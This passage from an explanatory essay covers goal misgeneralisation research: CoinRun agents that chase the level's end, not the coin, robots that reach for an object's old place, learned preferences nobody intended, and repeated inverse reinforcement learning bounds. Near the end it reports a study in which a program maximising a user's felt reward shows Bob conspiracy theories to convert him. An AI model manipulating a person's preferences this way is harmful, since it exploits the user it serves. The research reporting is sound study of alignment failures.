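False beliefs are harder to rule out, since the agent may not have recognised a coin in an unusual place. However, Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward. Across 950 images, its estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but a visible coin made no detectable difference at any stage. The critic's estimate apparently depended little on the coin, even when the coin was in its usual place at the end of the level.

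That leaves a misread reward or a habit. The agent hadn't memorised a sequence of moves, because every level was different. But it might have been heading for the wall rather than just moving right, so the experimenters made the wall permeable. The agent went through it in all 114 cases. Yet the critic gave its highest value to the spot just before the wall. It had learned a different goal from the part of the agent that chose the moves, so an observer who relied on the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop.

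Langosco and colleagues also offer a formula for telling a goal from a habit. It compares two probabilities for the agent's path:

P(path | some goal) = Σ P(path | R) P(R)

P(path | some habit) = Σ P(path | d) P(d)

R ranges over possible rewards, and d ranges over fixed rules that choose an action from what is directly in front of the agent. The researchers tested the calculation on paths in a 20 × 20 grid. It gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to an agent that walked efficiently to where the goal used to be, even though the agent went to the wrong place. It gave 0.07 to an agent that knew a single memorised route and otherwise wandered at random. The researchers had generated these paths to be clear examples of each type, and they say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

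#### How much variety changes the result

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomness helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports another replication, in which spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to pursue coins anywhere.

The two per cent figure doesn't hold for every task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained simulated mice in mazes. When the cheese was usually in one corner, the mice learned to go to the corner unless about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was also about 10% in a task with keys and chests. When the cheese usually lay on a dish, separating the two in about 1% of mazes was enough.

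They also prove that rare exceptions may not correct the policy. Suppose a policy can lose at most 1 in any maze, and 1% of mazes distinguish the cheese from the corner. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may leave it unchanged. Their remedy is to train more often on mazes where the mouse scores furthest below the best it could have achieved. With this method, 1% was enough in the corner task too.

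These percentages show how much variety an agent needs in training to learn the intended goal. An observer may need only one informative level, but it has to be among the levels they watch. If 2% of levels have a moved coin, someone who watches 50 levels has a 64% chance of seeing at least one.

### Robots that reach for the old place

The same effect appears in recent robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these models, which had succeeded more than 90% of the time on a standard set of simulated tasks. When the experimenters moved the objects, two models failed completely on one group of tasks, and the best, π0.5, succeeded 38% of the time. The arms reached for where the object had been in training. They still made the grasping motion when the object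 was gone, and replacing the instruction with meaningless letters hardly changed the movement.

A robot that keeps reaching for an object's old place seems to be acting from habit, but the habit could depend on the scene or on the instruction. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. They first swapped the requested object with another one, as in Woodward's toy test. Five of six models closed the gripper almost exclusively at the old place, and π0.5 reached the moved object in only 42 of 200 attempts. They then restored the scene and asked for a different object in it. Three models went to the original object's place, so the scene was controlling them. The other three, including π0.5 in most attempts, went to where the newly requested object had been in its own training scenes, so they were responding to the instruction but not to the current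 scene.

In π0.5, the internal attention linked to the object's name followed the object to its new position. This is evidence against a false belief about where the object was, which an observer might still suspect. Zhang and colleagues then blocked two routes from the instruction to the arm, one at a time. By a stricter count, the unmodified model had reached the moved object 29 times out of 200. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The model was therefore using information about the new position, but the direct route usually overrode it. In the original scenes, the model reached the object 199 times out of 200 even without the direct route, so watching it there would not have revealed the conflict between the two routes.

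#### Stable preferences nobody intended

An agent can have stable preferences even when a prediction about it fails. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. They scored every object for each agent and used the scores to predict choices they had held back. In about 90% of pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, although training hadn't required the agents to choose consistently between the objects.

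The agents' preferences were hard to guess from the training goal alone. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. After Brown and Young retrained agents to find a second object, the agents still placed some value on features of the first. It may therefore be only partly true that the reward has changed, and an observer who discards the old model completely could lose useful information.

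Language-model agents can look reliable under one kind of change but not another. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids described in text. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. But when they added a key that opened nothing, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The agent might like keys, or it might wrongly expect to need one. An observer could test this by telling the agent there are no locked doors.

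The agent also made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls, although its goal was the same. If a new layout is harder as well as different, a failure may only show that the agent couldn't find the way.

### A fixed reward plus a known task

Sometimes part of the reward changes and the observer knows how. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the total reward as

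Y = θ* + R

Here θ* belongs to the person and stays the same in every task, while R belongs to the current task. The observer knows R but not θ*. For a driver, R might reward getting into a parking space, and θ* would include not boxing in the neighbouring cars.

Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 per step in the café and nothing in the library, and a colleague offers it 2 per step to work in the library today. It goes to the library. An observer who knows about the offer has no reason to suspect that the agent's tastes have changed, but an observer who doesn't could easily infer that they have. If the offer is only 0.5 and the agent still goes to the café, an observer who knows about the offer learns that the café is worth at least 0.5 more per step than the library.

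In the main version of the problem, tasks arrive in any order, and the layout can change along with R. For each task, a program proposes a policy. If the policy would lose at most ε in the person's total reward, the person accepts it. Otherwise, the person is surprised and shows the program what they would have done. The aim is to limit the number of surprises.

#### How the bound works

The program keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) of candidates for θ* and always acts on the one at the centre. A surprise means that the person's policy is better than the program's under the true reward. Under the central candidate, the program's policy was at least as good. The true θ* must therefore lie on one side of a cut through the centre, so the program discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains.

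With d unknown numbers in θ*, each surprise multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))). The volume can't shrink for ever, because a candidate within ε/2 of the truth never gets discarded. Comparing the starting volume with the smallest possible final volume gives

number of surprises ≤ 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε)

In the hall, d is 2, because there are three states and adding the same constant to all three rewards changes nothing. If going to the café for good is worth 1 and ε is 0.1, there can be at most 48 surprises, even over a million tasks. Making ε ten times smaller raises the limit only to 76, but having ten unknown numbers instead of two would raise it to about 1,060. Amin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method will have a number of surprises at least proportional to d log(1/ε).

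#### What the bound assumes

The guarantee needs θ* to stay fixed and to depend only on the state, with no entry larger than 1 in size. The program must know R and the layout exactly. The person has to choose optimally and notice every policy that loses more than ε. (If the person demonstrates single trips instead of complete policies, a similar bound holds with high probability, but it also grows with 1/ε².)

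There can be few surprises even if the program hasn't found θ*. If layout 1 comes up every day, one demonstration is enough to satisfy the person forever, and the program never learns whether the library is worth 0 or 0.7, so it could make a mistake as soon as the café moves five steps away.

A 49th surprise in the hall would also prove that one of the assumptions listed above is false, and a contradiction may appear much earlier. A person who enjoys the left door goes left in both layouts, which implies that the café is at least as good as the library and the library at least as good as the café. The only fixed reward on rooms that fits both choices is indifference, but an indifferent person wouldn't object when the program goes right. The program can't tell from this whether the person's tastes changed, the person made a mistake, or the reward depends on something other than the room. To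 distinguish these, it needs tests like the toll and the return to layout 1.

### When preferences depend on the context

There may be no single θ* to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that when people train a reward model, they usually judge something specific to one context, such as how well a robot achieves its goal or a reply follows instructions, rather than what they want overall. A model of those judgements therefore won't generalise to other contexts. The agent in the hall may likewise want coffee at eleven in the morning without having a general preference for cafés.

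An observer can always reply by making the context part of the state. A single reward function can then give "café in the morning" a reward of 1 and "café in the evening" a reward of 0. This weakens the predictions, because an observer who has seen the agent only in the morning can no longer predict what it will do in the evening. With five contexts that have nothing in common, the limit of 48 surprises rises to about 240. If every occasion counts as a new context, the reward function can fit any behaviour, so the observer can't use it to predict what the agent will do next.

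Explaining a failed prediction by saying that the agent's preferences depend on context is useful only if contexts recur. An agent that drinks coffee every morning and reads every evening has a preference that depends on the time of day. If it starts reading at all hours from Tuesday onwards, its preferences have probably changed. To tell the two cases apart, the observer has to watch the agent at the same times of day before and after the failed prediction.

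Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, propose a compromise that keeps more predictive power. Suppose a robot has learned to ignore a stove, and the stove then becomes hot. If the robot treated this as a new context with its own reward, it would have to learn everything again. They argue that the person's preference for safety over speed hasn't changed, and that the heat only makes distance from the stove more important. Their method therefore learns the lasting preference separately from how much each feature matters in a given context. In a 12-person study, participants taught it their own preferences. The observer still has to learn how context affects each feature, but it can reuse that knowledge for other people and preferences.

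Adding context to the state solves less of the problem for a helper than for a predictor. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study people whose preferences change, sometimes because of what the helper does. In their example, a program can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one, which gives him a reward of −100, but it turns him into a believer who gets a reward of 100 from each later one. A program that maximises the sum of Bob's rewards as he feels them will convert him if it has more than two steps to do it in. The program should never show him any according to his original reward, but always according to his later one. An observer who knows which state Bob is in can predict his reaction, but a helper also has to decide which reward should count, and can't determine that from Bob's behaviour.
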